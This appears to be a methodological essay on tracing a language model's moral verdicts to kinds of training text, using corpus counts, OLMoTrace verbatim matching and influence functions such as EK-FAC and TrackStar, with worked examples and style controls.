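The same psalm appears on thousands of websites, so the number of scriptural documents depends on how the developer treats copies. Ettinger and colleagues began with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and then removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. They also cut repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, roughly 90 English words, keeping at least one occurrence of each. A sermon that quotes the story of the midwives in full may therefore have lost the quotation, though a single quoted verse is kept. The researcher should label the text that remains, because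 the model learned from it.

After removing duplicates, Ettinger and colleagues scored pages for quality, discarded the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. If the mix contains 1,000 sermons once each and 200 advice threads seven times each, scripture outnumbers advice five to one in unique documents, but training includes 1,400 copies of advice threads and only 1,000 sermons. A researcher should report both counts, because the count with repeats better measures what the model trained on, while the count of unique documents shows how varied the writing was.

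The quality scores may favour some strands. The classifier's examples of good text included chatbot conversations and answers from *Explain Like I'm Five*, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple words, so an explanatory forum reply probably scores higher than a page of the King James Bible.

### A political precedent

No published study appears to have sorted a pretraining corpus into scripture, law, advice and philosophy. The closest template is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), in which Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled training documents, classified their political leaning, counted their stances on eight policy issues and compared the counts with the stances of the trained models. They examined Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose pretraining corpora do not overlap.

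Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On 2,923 news articles labelled by people, the pair reached an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are right, with recall, the share of relevant documents that get the label. Recall was lower for left-leaning articles (59%) than for right-leaning ones (75%). On a set of training documents, recall was 81% for left-leaning documents and 89% for right-leaning ones.

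| Training data | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
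| Olmo 3, preference optimization | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Because the classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, the true ratios may be higher. Adjusting only for recall would raise the ratio in Olmo 3's pretraining data from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3, depending on the test set used. A moral classifier could introduce the same kind of error if it recognised condemnation more easily than permission.

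Leaning is a coarse label, so Ceron and colleagues also classified stances on issues such as migration and welfare. Two people labelled 200 training documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on each issue. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.655, ranging from 0.887 on environmental protection to 0.483 on restrictive financial policy. The annotator with more experience in political science settled the disagreements. GPT-5.4-mini reached an average F1 of 0.81 against the resulting labels and then classified the larger samples. The score for an issue is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59.

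To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions and drew 30 answers per version. The correlation across the eight issues between the stances in the data and those of the models averaged 0.88 over seven pairings. Six of these are in the table, and the seventh, between the preference data and Olmo 3's final instruction-tuned model, also had a correlation of 0.93.

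### What eight points cannot show

The correlations suggesting that models get their politics from their data each rest on only eight points, so the uncertainty is large. Falcon2's correlation is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's interval includes zero.

The choice of issues also makes high correlations easy to get. The left usually supports four of the policies and opposes the other four. In RefinedWeb, the first four have positive scores and the other four have negative ones. A hypothetical model with equally strong left-leaning scores on all eight issues would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon2 does. The correlation may therefore reflect a single general lean shared by model and corpus, with little match on individual issues.

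It also doesn't show that a model's stances come from its own corpus in particular. The stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2's answers would probably fit data it never saw almost as well. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as "associative rather than causal". To establish a cause, someone would have to change the documents, retrain the model and see whether its stances changed.

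A moral study that only counted verdicts in each strand would have the same weakness. The counts are still useful because they show whether a strand contains the verdict that attribution later traces to it. If hardly any advice threads in the corpus excuse white lies, a high influence score for advice on a verdict excusing them needs another explanation.

### Checks for the moral version

Human readers should label a sample before any classifier does. At least two of them should have no stake in the conjecture, and between them they should know enough law, theology and philosophy to recognise an argument that isn't labelled as one. The researcher should report kappa for each strand, since the average can be high even when the readers barely agree on one strand. If they disagree about what counts as philosophy, training a classifier on their labels will not resolve the disagreement.

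The sample has to be enriched with relevant text. Of more than 194,000 documents from RefinedWeb, only 514 took a side on restricting migration, which is a far more common subject than lies about wedding speeches. If one document in 10,000 takes a side on white lies, a random sample of 500,000 will contain about 50 of them, split among four strands. Ceron and colleagues used an embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning, to find text close to the policy statements, and chose their 200 test documents from that text. A moral study could search for likely documents in the same way and keep a random sample to estimate how common relevant documents are.

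Documents that argue in more than one way need a mixed category. WebOrganizer assigns only the most prominent topic and format, whereas Hojel and colleagues allow a second label, which would suit the churchgoer's Reddit comment citing the Bible. The researcher can run the analysis once without the mixed documents and once with each one divided among the kinds of argument it contains. A result that appears in only one run depends on the labelling.

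Each document's verdict should be labelled separately from its strand, using one of four labels: "wrong", "permissible", "both" or "neither". Whoever assigns the verdict should not see the strand label, or they may assume that sermons condemn and forums excuse. The researcher should also measure recall separately for each verdict within each strand. Suppose scripture contains equal numbers of documents that condemn and permit white lies, but the classifier finds 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. On the same scale as the political scores, scripture would score 0.14 towards "wrong" when the true figure is zero.

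## Matching the model's words to training text

The way to trace a verdict that takes the least compute is to search the training corpus for the words the model used. The search takes seconds and needs no gradients, but it doesn't show whether any document it finds affected the answer. One large study has applied this method to moral reasoning, and it is easy to read too much into the results.

### How OLMoTrace finds a match

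*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, an Ai2 model older than Olmo 3, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the tool relies on an index called infini-gram. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built it on a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of what follows. For the text "a lie is a lie", the order is:

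1. "a lie" (starting at the fourth word)
2. "a lie is a lie" (first word)
3. "is a lie" (third word)
4. "lie" (fifth word)
5. "lie is a lie" (second word)

Both occurrences of "a lie" are now next to each other, and the same holds for any phrase in a corpus of any size. A program can find them by looking at the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeating. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. If the full phrase isn't in the corpus, the same search finds the longest beginning of it that is, because one of the two entries on either side of where the phrase would be starts with those words. The index needs 7 bytes per token, so Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would need about 41 terabytes of disk, but no graphics processors.

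OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half. The tool then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or to contain rare words. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing ten at random if there are more. On 98 test conversations, with answers of 458 tokens on average, this took 4.46 seconds per answer.

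A retrieved document may share one phrase with the answer and nothing else. OLMoTrace therefore ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine formula for how well a document fits a query. The query here is the user's prompt plus the model's answer. For each word in the query, BM25 adds this amount to the document's score:

IDF × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × d/D))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, d is the document's length and D is the average length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain. The constants k and b are often set to 1.5 and 0.75. With these values, a word that occurs once in a document of average length adds 1 × IDF, and one that occurs ten times adds only 2.17 × IDF, so repeating "lie" adds little to a page's score. The length term stops long documents from scoring well merely because they contain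 more words.

BM25 ignores word order, which is a serious limitation for moral questions. A sermon condemning kind lies and an essay defending them can use nearly the same words and get nearly the same score. OLMoTrace also computes IDF over only the retrieved documents, so scores for the two prompts in a verdict pair are not comparable. Researchers still often use BM25 as a baseline when testing influence scores.

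### Why a match is not a cause

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output. An exact match can be real training text and still be unnecessary for the output, as an experiment in Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows. They trained language models and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted text that overlapped only partly, the figure fell to about 1%, so the models had learned most of these passages from near-copies and fragments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test with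 only exact copies deleted, using a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which completed 74.4% of the passages.

Ordinary language also produces matches by chance. The infini-gram researchers compared human writing with a 360-billion-token corpus from which they had removed overlapping documents. At the median position in the human writing, the previous six tokens appeared in the same order in the corpus. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that almost all text, by people or models, shares 30-character strings with the web, though models share more and longer ones. A model's match rate therefore means little without the rate for people answering the same question.

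The answer "Yes. A kind lie is still a lie" is so short that most of its matches would probably be accidental. A one-word verdict such as "wrong" is worse, since the word must occur in millions of documents. To use OLMoTrace on a verdict pair, the researcher has to ask the model to explain its verdicts, and the search then mainly traces the explanation.

Rewording causes the opposite error, where the search misses a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions, measuring how highly it ranked the true source. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method. Every new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared. A model that rewords a sermon as friendly advice would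 break the match in the same way.

### Moral reasoning in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish to 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the questions were translations from English or Chinese, and the rest came from native speakers of each language.

On questions translated from English, the models' Spanish verdicts differed from their English ones 18% of the time, and their Chinese verdicts differed 21% of the time. One question concerns someone who has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. One model accepted this as reasonable in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic.

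The explanations were more alike across languages. Llama-3.3-70B scored the explanations of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, for their reliance on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce, received the most weight in five of the six languages (38% to 56%). In Hindi, deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, received the most, at 38%. Divine command theory, which bases morality on God's will, never exceeded 3%. Some of this convergence may come from the prompts, because each set used the same instruction in every language. One set described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and another asked about duties.

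To trace the explanations, the researchers needed a model with public training data, so they switched to OLMo-2-32B. They searched its training data for text matching 26,382 of its English responses. More than 90% of the retrieved documents came from DCLM, a filtered crawl of the web, and 96.4% came from pretraining data. Only about 3.1% of the response tokens matched. Of the matched text, 86% was in the model's step-by-step reasoning and about 1% was in the field containing the verdict. Responses with correct and incorrect verdicts had the same amount of overlap. The sources differed in other languages, with DCLM supplying about half of the documents for Chinese responses and only 18% for Russian ones.

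Farid and colleagues conclude that similar moral reasoning can arise from different training evidence, and that the model abstracts from varied texts more than it copies them.

DCLM and pretraining each make up most of the training data, so their figures are less informative than they look. Bordt and Pawelczyk say OLMo 2's pretraining mix is primarily DCLM. The table compares each stage's share of the retrieved documents with its share of all training documents, calculated from counts by Liu, Blanton and colleagues.

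| Training stage | Share of all documents | Share of documents retrieved for English responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Midtraining | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.05% | 2.8% |

Pretraining documents turn up among the matches about as often as they would in a random draw, while post-training documents turn up about 50 times as often. Farid and colleagues suggest that post-training data may match because it contains explanations written in a style similar to the model's, regardless of where the model acquired its moral knowledge.

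### Would a single strand look any different?

The claim that similar reasoning arises from different evidence combines results from two models, since Qwen's explanations were the ones that converged, but OLMo's were the ones traced to training text. The method also produces some of the differences in evidence, because a word-for-word search on a Russian explanation will mostly return Russian text, even if the model learned the underlying idea from English.

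Low overlap doesn't show whether a model's moral verdicts come from one strand of training text or many. Suppose a model had learned all its morals from sermons. It would still have to answer the wedding question by writing about a dull speech, a sister and a friend, and few sermons mention all three. Most of its sentences would therefore be new, and its overlap could easily be 3% as well. The same would be true of a model that had learned "wrong" from scripture and "permissible" from advice forums. The low figure is evidence against the cruder idea that models recite stored moral judgments, but the conjecture about rival strands doesn't depend on that idea.

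It is unclear what the 3.1% measures. The main text calls it a share of tokens, but the appendix calls it "span density" and reports a cap of 0.05, in line with OLMoTrace's limit of one match per 20 tokens. If the figure counts matches per token, the share of matched words must be several times higher, because each match covers several words. Either way, the result depends partly on the limit, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues set to keep the display uncluttered, because the search discards any matches beyond it.

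The most important gap for the conjecture is that "web crawl" combines many strands. The pages that the search returned most often for English responses include a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, a debate about utilitarianism, a Christian pastor's blog and an essay on consequentialism from the forum LessWrong. A table of corpora can put the blog and the essay in the same row, so two verdicts with entirely different sources could both be listed as "90% DCLM".

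A researcher could label each retrieved document by its strand of the training data, then compare each strand's share of the matches for the two prompts in a verdict pair. The comparison needs a baseline, since a strand that supplies 5% of the corpus should supply some matches by chance. Running the same search on explanations that people wrote for the two prompts would also help. If those explanations match the strands in the same proportions as the model's, the pattern probably comes from how people usually discuss the subject and reveals little about the model.

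### Answers that leave out religion

Even with strand labels, matching may undercount scripture. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday ethical and personal questions, including "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" Another model checked each answer for any mention of a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation, and found one in only about 8% of them.

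That figure is probably too low for everyday questions in general. The researchers asked 1,125 Americans how much they would expect religion to come up in answers to 343 questions, then kept the 150 questions on which the models fell furthest short of those expectations. Still, the rate is so low that a search based on the wording of typical answers would have little religious language to match.

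Wingate and colleagues note that an answer may agree with religious values without mentioning religion. Sermons could have made a model more likely to call the lie about the speech wrong, even if it explains the verdict only in terms of trust and respect. OLMoTrace would then return pages about trust and respect. The researchers also suggest that developers' training may favour secular, therapeutic advice. If so, the words in an explanation could come from a later stage of training than the verdict.

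When a model does quote scripture, matching is likely to overstate scripture's influence. Thousands of sites copy the verse about lying lips exactly, in one of a few standard wordings, whereas forum users can excuse a white lie in many different ways. Scripture would therefore produce more matches even if advice threads had more influence on the verdict.

### Where matching helps

Word-for-word search works best on text that has a fixed form. If the model's explanation includes a Bible verse, a line from a statute or a sentence of Kant's, the search can show whether the training data contains those words and on which pages. It can also identify stock phrases. A phrase that appears in sermons, legal blogs and forum threads is poor evidence for any one strand, so the researcher can discount it.

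Matching is also a quick way to find candidate documents. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes a case at Ai2 in which the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. The team used OLMoTrace to find the false date in post-training examples, then removed such dates from the data for the 32-billion-parameter model. A date is an easy case because few documents would state a model's cutoff. The texts that taught a model to excuse white lies are likely to be far more numerous and varied.

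The index can also search for phrases that the model never wrote. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, a query can combine several phrases with AND or OR and limit the distance between them, so a researcher could look for "white lie" near "sin" or near "not the asshole". For combined queries, the tool by default samples the occurrences of any phrase that appears more than 50,000 times, so it may report zero matches even when some documents match. A zero for two common phrases therefore needs to be rechecked with a higher sampling threshold.

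For the wedding speech, the researcher would run both kinds of search for both prompts and add the documents found to the pool that the influence calculation will score. The pool should also include the results of an embedding search like the one Ceron and colleagues used, which may find the reworded sermons that exact matching misses. It should also include a random sample from each strand, because otherwise the calculation could only rank documents that someone already had a reason to suspect.

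## Computing influence on two opposed verdicts

To compare the sources of two opposed verdicts, the researcher needs two influence scores for every training document, one for the model's response to the bare question and one for its response to the request for advice. The researcher can compute these scores with influence functions, without retraining the model.

### From one document to a change in the verdict

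Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted influence functions to modern machine learning. The derivation uses these symbols:

- θ is the list of the model's parameters, and θ* is its value after training.
- z₁, …, zₙ are the n training documents, and z is the one under study.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on a document, which is minus the log-probability the model gives to its text.
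- ε is a small extra weight on z.
- f(θ) is the output measured, here the log-odds of "wrong" after one of the prompts.
- ∇ marks a gradient with respect to the parameters.
- H is the Hessian of the average training loss at θ*.

Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. With extra weight on z, it would instead minimise

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/n adds a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/n removes the document. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. A small change in ε upsets that balance, and the parameters have to move until the gradient is zero again. Differentiating the balance with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

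H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is the shift in the parameters per unit of extra weight. The last step is the chain rule, which converts the shift into a change in the output:

df/dε = −∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The minus sign disappears if g(z) stands for −∇L(z, θ*), the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters. The influence score is then

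I(z) = ∇f · H⁻¹ g(z)

A document has a positive score if giving it more weight raises the log-odds of "wrong" over "permissible", and a negative score if it lowers them. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention, in which removing a document with a positive score should make the model less confident in the output. Koh and Liang measured the loss on a test example instead, so helpful documents have negative scores in their paper. Using code written for one convention and interpreting the scores by the other reverses every conclusion. A simple way to check the sign is to score a text made of the prompt followed by "wrong", counting only the loss on the answer. The score should be positive.

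The scores are rates of change, so they have to be scaled to estimate the effect of a single document. One extra copy of a document has a weight of 1/n, so in Olmo 3's mix of 3.87 billion documents, its estimated effect is the score divided by 3.87 billion. At a true minimum, the gradients from all the training documents sum to zero, and so do their scores. When scores are averaged within a strand, a positive average for scripture therefore means that scripture shifts the model towards "wrong" more than the corpus as a whole does.

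### A model with two parameters

In a toy model with two parameters and Hessian diag(4, 1), changing the first parameter raises the training loss four times as much as changing the second by the same amount. A scriptural text pushes the parameters along (4, 0), and a forum thread pushes them along (0, −1). Multiplying these pushes by the inverse Hessian, diag(1/4, 1), gives shifts of (1, 0) and (0, −1).

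The gradient of the log-odds of "wrong" is (1, 0.2) on the bare question and (0.2, 1) on the request for advice. Scripture's influence on the bare question is 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.0. The table gives the other scores and repeats the calculation without the Hessian. Its last row adds a forum comment, with a push of (4, −2), that quotes a commandment and then excuses the lie.

| Document | Bare question | Request for advice | Bare question, no Hessian | Request for advice, no Hessian |
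|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Forum thread | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Mixed comment | 0.6 | −1.8 | 3.6 | −1.2 |

The first two rows match the conjecture. Scripture pushes the model towards "wrong" on both prompts, but its effect is five times as large on the bare question as on the request for advice. The forum thread pushes the model towards "permissible" on both prompts, but its effect is five times as large on the request for advice.

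Ignoring the Hessian quadruples the scripture scores. On the request for advice, scripture then looks almost as important as the forum thread, at 0.8 against −1.0. The error is worse for the mixed comment. With the Hessian, the comment has three times as much effect on the request for advice as on the bare question, and without the Hessian the ratio is reversed. Koh and Liang found a similar error in a model that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

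### Replacing the inverse Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can compute it, let alone invert it. It also may not have a useful inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may still curve downwards in some directions when they stop.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, handles the second problem by replacing H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian with no negative curvature, and the damping term λI adds a small amount of curvature in every direction. This slightly changes what the score approximates, which is now the effect of training the model a little more on the document while a penalty keeps its parameters and predictions close to where they were. A separate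 test is needed to tell whether the score also predicts the result of retraining from scratch.

The size of the matrix still requires an approximation, and there are three common ones.

*Gradient similarity* omits the Hessian by replacing it with the identity matrix, so it needs only a gradient for each document and each prompt. It also produces the error shown in the last two columns of the table, although rescaling the gradients, as described below, can partly correct this.

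*TrackStar* estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, first divide each entry of a gradient by its typical size during training, which the training program already keeps a record of. They then compress the gradient and multiply it by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix that records which directions are large across many gradients. This shrinks the common directions. Finally, they scale each gradient to length 1 and take the dot product of document and query. The matrix is a mixture:

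R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train

R_train comes from training documents and R_eval from the queries. The λ here is a mixing weight, not a damping term. Chang and colleagues added R_eval because their queries shared templates such as "is located in the following country", and many of the top-ranked documents matched only the template.

*EK-FAC*, the method in Anthropic's study, keeps more of the structure of the Gauss-Newton matrix. It treats each layer of the model separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact matrix would have about 281 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates it with two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This approximation is accurate only if the inputs and those gradients are independent, so EK-FAC keeps the directions given by the two small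 matrices but re-estimates the curvature along each one. K-FAC is the same method without that correction.

The methods can rank documents differently, so a researcher who tries several could report whichever favours the conjecture. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns against this and notes that one type of method may give an incomplete view. EK-FAC is a reasonable main choice because it models the curvature most closely. The researcher should commit to it before seeing any scores and publish the gradient-similarity results alongside the EK-FAC results.

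With any of these methods, it is faster to compute H⁻¹∇f once for each prompt and then take the dot product of the resulting vector with every document's gradient. Starting from the documents would mean repeating the slow multiplication by H⁻¹ for each of them.

### Compressing and rescaling gradients

A gradient has one entry per parameter, so storing one for each document would take far more space than the corpus. Random projection compresses each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, each a random weighted sum of the original entries. With enough of these sums, the dot product of two compressed gradients is close to that of the originals. Chang and colleagues reduced gradients from an 8-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers each. Compression loses some detail, and results for this model were still improving as the number of dimensions approached 65,536. The researcher can store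 the compressed gradients once and reuse them for every new prompt, which is especially useful in a study that needs many control questions.

Unit-normalising scales every gradient to length 1, so the dot product becomes a cosine, which measures only how closely two gradients point the same way. Without this step, long and irrelevant documents tend to rank highest because their gradients are large. Chang and colleagues tested the difference on a web corpus of 365 million passages. They trained the model for a single step on a top-ranked passage and measured the change in the probability of the answer. The average increase was 0.04% without unit-normalising and 1.95% with it.

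Unit normalisation has the drawback of giving very short texts too much weight. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used unit-normalised scores to trace facts that small models had learned from Wikipedia. About 22% of the ten most influential sentences per query were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The moral equivalents would be a single verse on its own page, or a forum comment consisting only of "NTA" ("Not the Asshole"). Strands differ in how much such text they contain, so the researcher should compare documents of similar length.

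Cosines, which are unit-normalised scores, are suitable for finding relevant documents or comparing patterns, but they don't estimate how far the log-odds would move. To predict the effect of removing a strand from the corpus, the researcher needs the unnormalised scores.

### The mirror-image trap

Scoring every document for both answers to a single prompt produces two sets of scores that differ only in sign, so the test needs verdict pairs. The derivation shows why the signs reverse.

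Suppose the two answers share all the probability, with p for "wrong" and 1 − p for "permissible". The log-odds is f = log(p / (1 − p)), and the gradients of the two log-probabilities are

∇ log p = (1 − p) ∇f

∇ log(1 − p) = −p ∇f

The gradients for the two verdicts point in exactly opposite directions. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7, a document with a score of 1.0 on the log-odds has a score of 0.3 for "wrong" and −0.7 for "permissible". If the gradients are normalised to unit length, the two scores differ only in sign. The same sign change appears in Koh and Liang's formula for a simple two-way classifier, which includes the test example's label as a factor of +1 or −1.

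The hundred documents that most support "wrong" and the hundred that most support "permissible" will therefore never have a document in common, even if one author wrote the whole corpus.

In practice the model also gives some probability to other openings, such as "It" or "Well". The gradients then aren't exact opposites, because a document that teaches the model to give one-word answers raises the probability of both verdicts. Scoring documents on the log-odds removes this shared effect, because that score equals the score for "wrong" minus the score for "permissible". Sindlinger and colleagues call such a difference an influence contrast. They used it to find the training sentences that taught a model grammar, comparing pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For reflexives, ranking documents only by their influence on the correct sentence was not enough.

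Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) solved the same problem for longer answers in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They drew ten answers to each question, had another model score each answer for harmfulness, and subtracted the question's average score from each score. The gradient weighted by these adjusted scores contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones and leaves out what all ten share, such as being in English. A researcher could trace whole explanations rather than one-word verdicts in the same way, by scoring ten replies for how strongly they condemn the lie.

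### Comparing the two prompts

The useful comparison is between two prompts, with the log-odds of "wrong" measured on both. A prompt's *influence profile* consists of the four strands' average scores on that prompt. In the toy example, where one document represents each strand, scripture scores 1.0 and advice −0.2 on the bare question, while scripture scores 0.2 and advice −1.0 on the request. The mathematics doesn't require two profiles to differ. If the same documents were behind both verdicts, scripture might score 0.6 and advice −0.6 on both prompts, and something else would have to explain the difference between the verdicts.

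Using the log-odds of "wrong" rather than its log-probability is important here. In a good verdict pair, the model might give "wrong" a probability of 0.95 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second, the request for advice. By the formula above, the gradient of the log-probability is then 0.05∇f on the first prompt and 0.95∇f on the second. Every strand would appear up to 19 times as influential on the request for advice, only because the model rarely answers "wrong" there. Switching to log-odds should otherwise do little harm to the scores. TrackStar performed almost as well when Chang and colleagues replaced the usual loss with log(p / (1 − p)), provided that they made the conversion for each token rather than for whole documents.

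*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) provides a precedent for comparing each document's influence on different prompts. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical answers, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and correlated the scores between questions. A document's influence on one mathematical answer usually predicted its influence on another that required the same procedure, such as finding the slope of a line. The models relied on a mostly different set of documents for each factual question.

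The same calculation on a verdict pair would give a strong positive correlation if the same documents push both answers the same way, and a weak one if the answers depend on different documents. It would use every scored document, whereas a correlation between two profiles would rest on only four averages. But a weak correlation alone wouldn't support the conjecture, since the documents behind the two verdicts could differ without belonging to different traditions. Checking whether they do requires the strand labels. A strong correlation could also mislead, because both prompts contain the words "wrong or permissible" and some documents may affect how the model uses those words in any context.

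Ruis and colleagues also had to compare answers of different lengths, so they divided each score by the answer's information content (its negative log-probability). This is unnecessary for one-word verdicts, but one prompt may still be more sensitive than the other to training text in general. The relative sizes of the scores within a profile are therefore more trustworthy than their overall size.

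### When style looks like morality

The request for advice reads like a forum post, and texts with a similar format tend to have aligned gradients. Forum text could therefore dominate the request's influence profile regardless of what that text contains about lying, and so produce the result the conjecture predicts.

Some evidence suggests that style is traceable on its own. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on literary texts from Project Gutenberg and had it continue sentences by various authors. They identified the passages that most influenced four of these continuations, removed up to 100 of those passages and retrained the model. This raised the loss on the continuations more than removing passages chosen by TrackStar or by two search methods. Authors also repeat their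 subjects and characters, so the effect can't be due to style alone. The method also wouldn't suit a verdict pair, because its scores are absolute values and don't distinguish support from opposition.

Measuring the log-odds helps but doesn't solve the problem. A document that only makes the model sound like a forum user should affect both answers about equally. However, processing a forum-like prompt may involve parameters that forum text adjusted more than other text did, so forum threads could still have large effects on any question in that style.

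The remedy is to ask non-moral questions in the same style. A control for the request for advice could be "I wrote the invitations for my friend's wedding and spelled 'grey' with an e, because that's how I learned it. Was that wrong or permissible?" The control for the bare question would be "Is it wrong or permissible to spell 'grey' with an e in a wedding invitation?" Both use the same answer words as the verdict pair. The researcher needs perhaps twenty controls for each style, and the model should answer "wrong" to half of them, for example when the writer spelled "wedding" with one d. The figures in this table are invented.

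| Strand | Request for advice about the lie | Average over controls in the same style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Law | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Advice | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Philosophy | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Most of the advice threads' effect on the verdict also appears on questions about spelling, perhaps because forum users tend to reassure people who tell a story about themselves. Only −0.3 is specific to the lie, although before the correction the threads seem to account for nearly the whole verdict.

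Averaging the control scores can hide a second kind of style effect. If advice threads scored 0.8 on the controls that get "wrong" and −0.8 on those that get "permissible", the average would be zero, even though the threads have a large effect on everything in this style. The researcher should therefore also report the average absolute value of the control scores. Here it would be 0.8, so a score of −1.0 on the lie would be hardly remarkable.

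Moral questions on which the model gives the same verdict in both styles are another useful control. For example, the model might condemn stealing from a friend in both styles, while advice threads still dominate the profile for the forum-like version. In that case, their dominance can't by itself explain why the verdict on the white lie changes.

The calculation itself can also be adjusted to reduce the effect of style. According to Anthropic, the bottom and top layers of its models captured detailed wording while the middle layers generalised at a more thematic level, so a profile computed from the middle layers alone should depend less on style. Another option is to change the R_eval matrix in TrackStar. Chang and colleagues note that it can be computed from any set of examples that defines what is less relevant, so the control questions could be used. The matrix would then shrink the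 directions common to forum-like questions, but if a verdict depends on those same directions, this could also shrink the influence behind the verdict.

Word order may cause a subtler bias. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that training text had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A forum thread, like the request for advice, puts the story before the judgment, but a commandment often puts "thou shalt not" before the act. Scripture could therefore score lower than its subject matter would suggest. This effect may reflect how models learn rather than an error in the method. A researcher could investigate it by comparing the scores of sermons that describe a lie before condemning it with those of sermons that begin with the condemnation.

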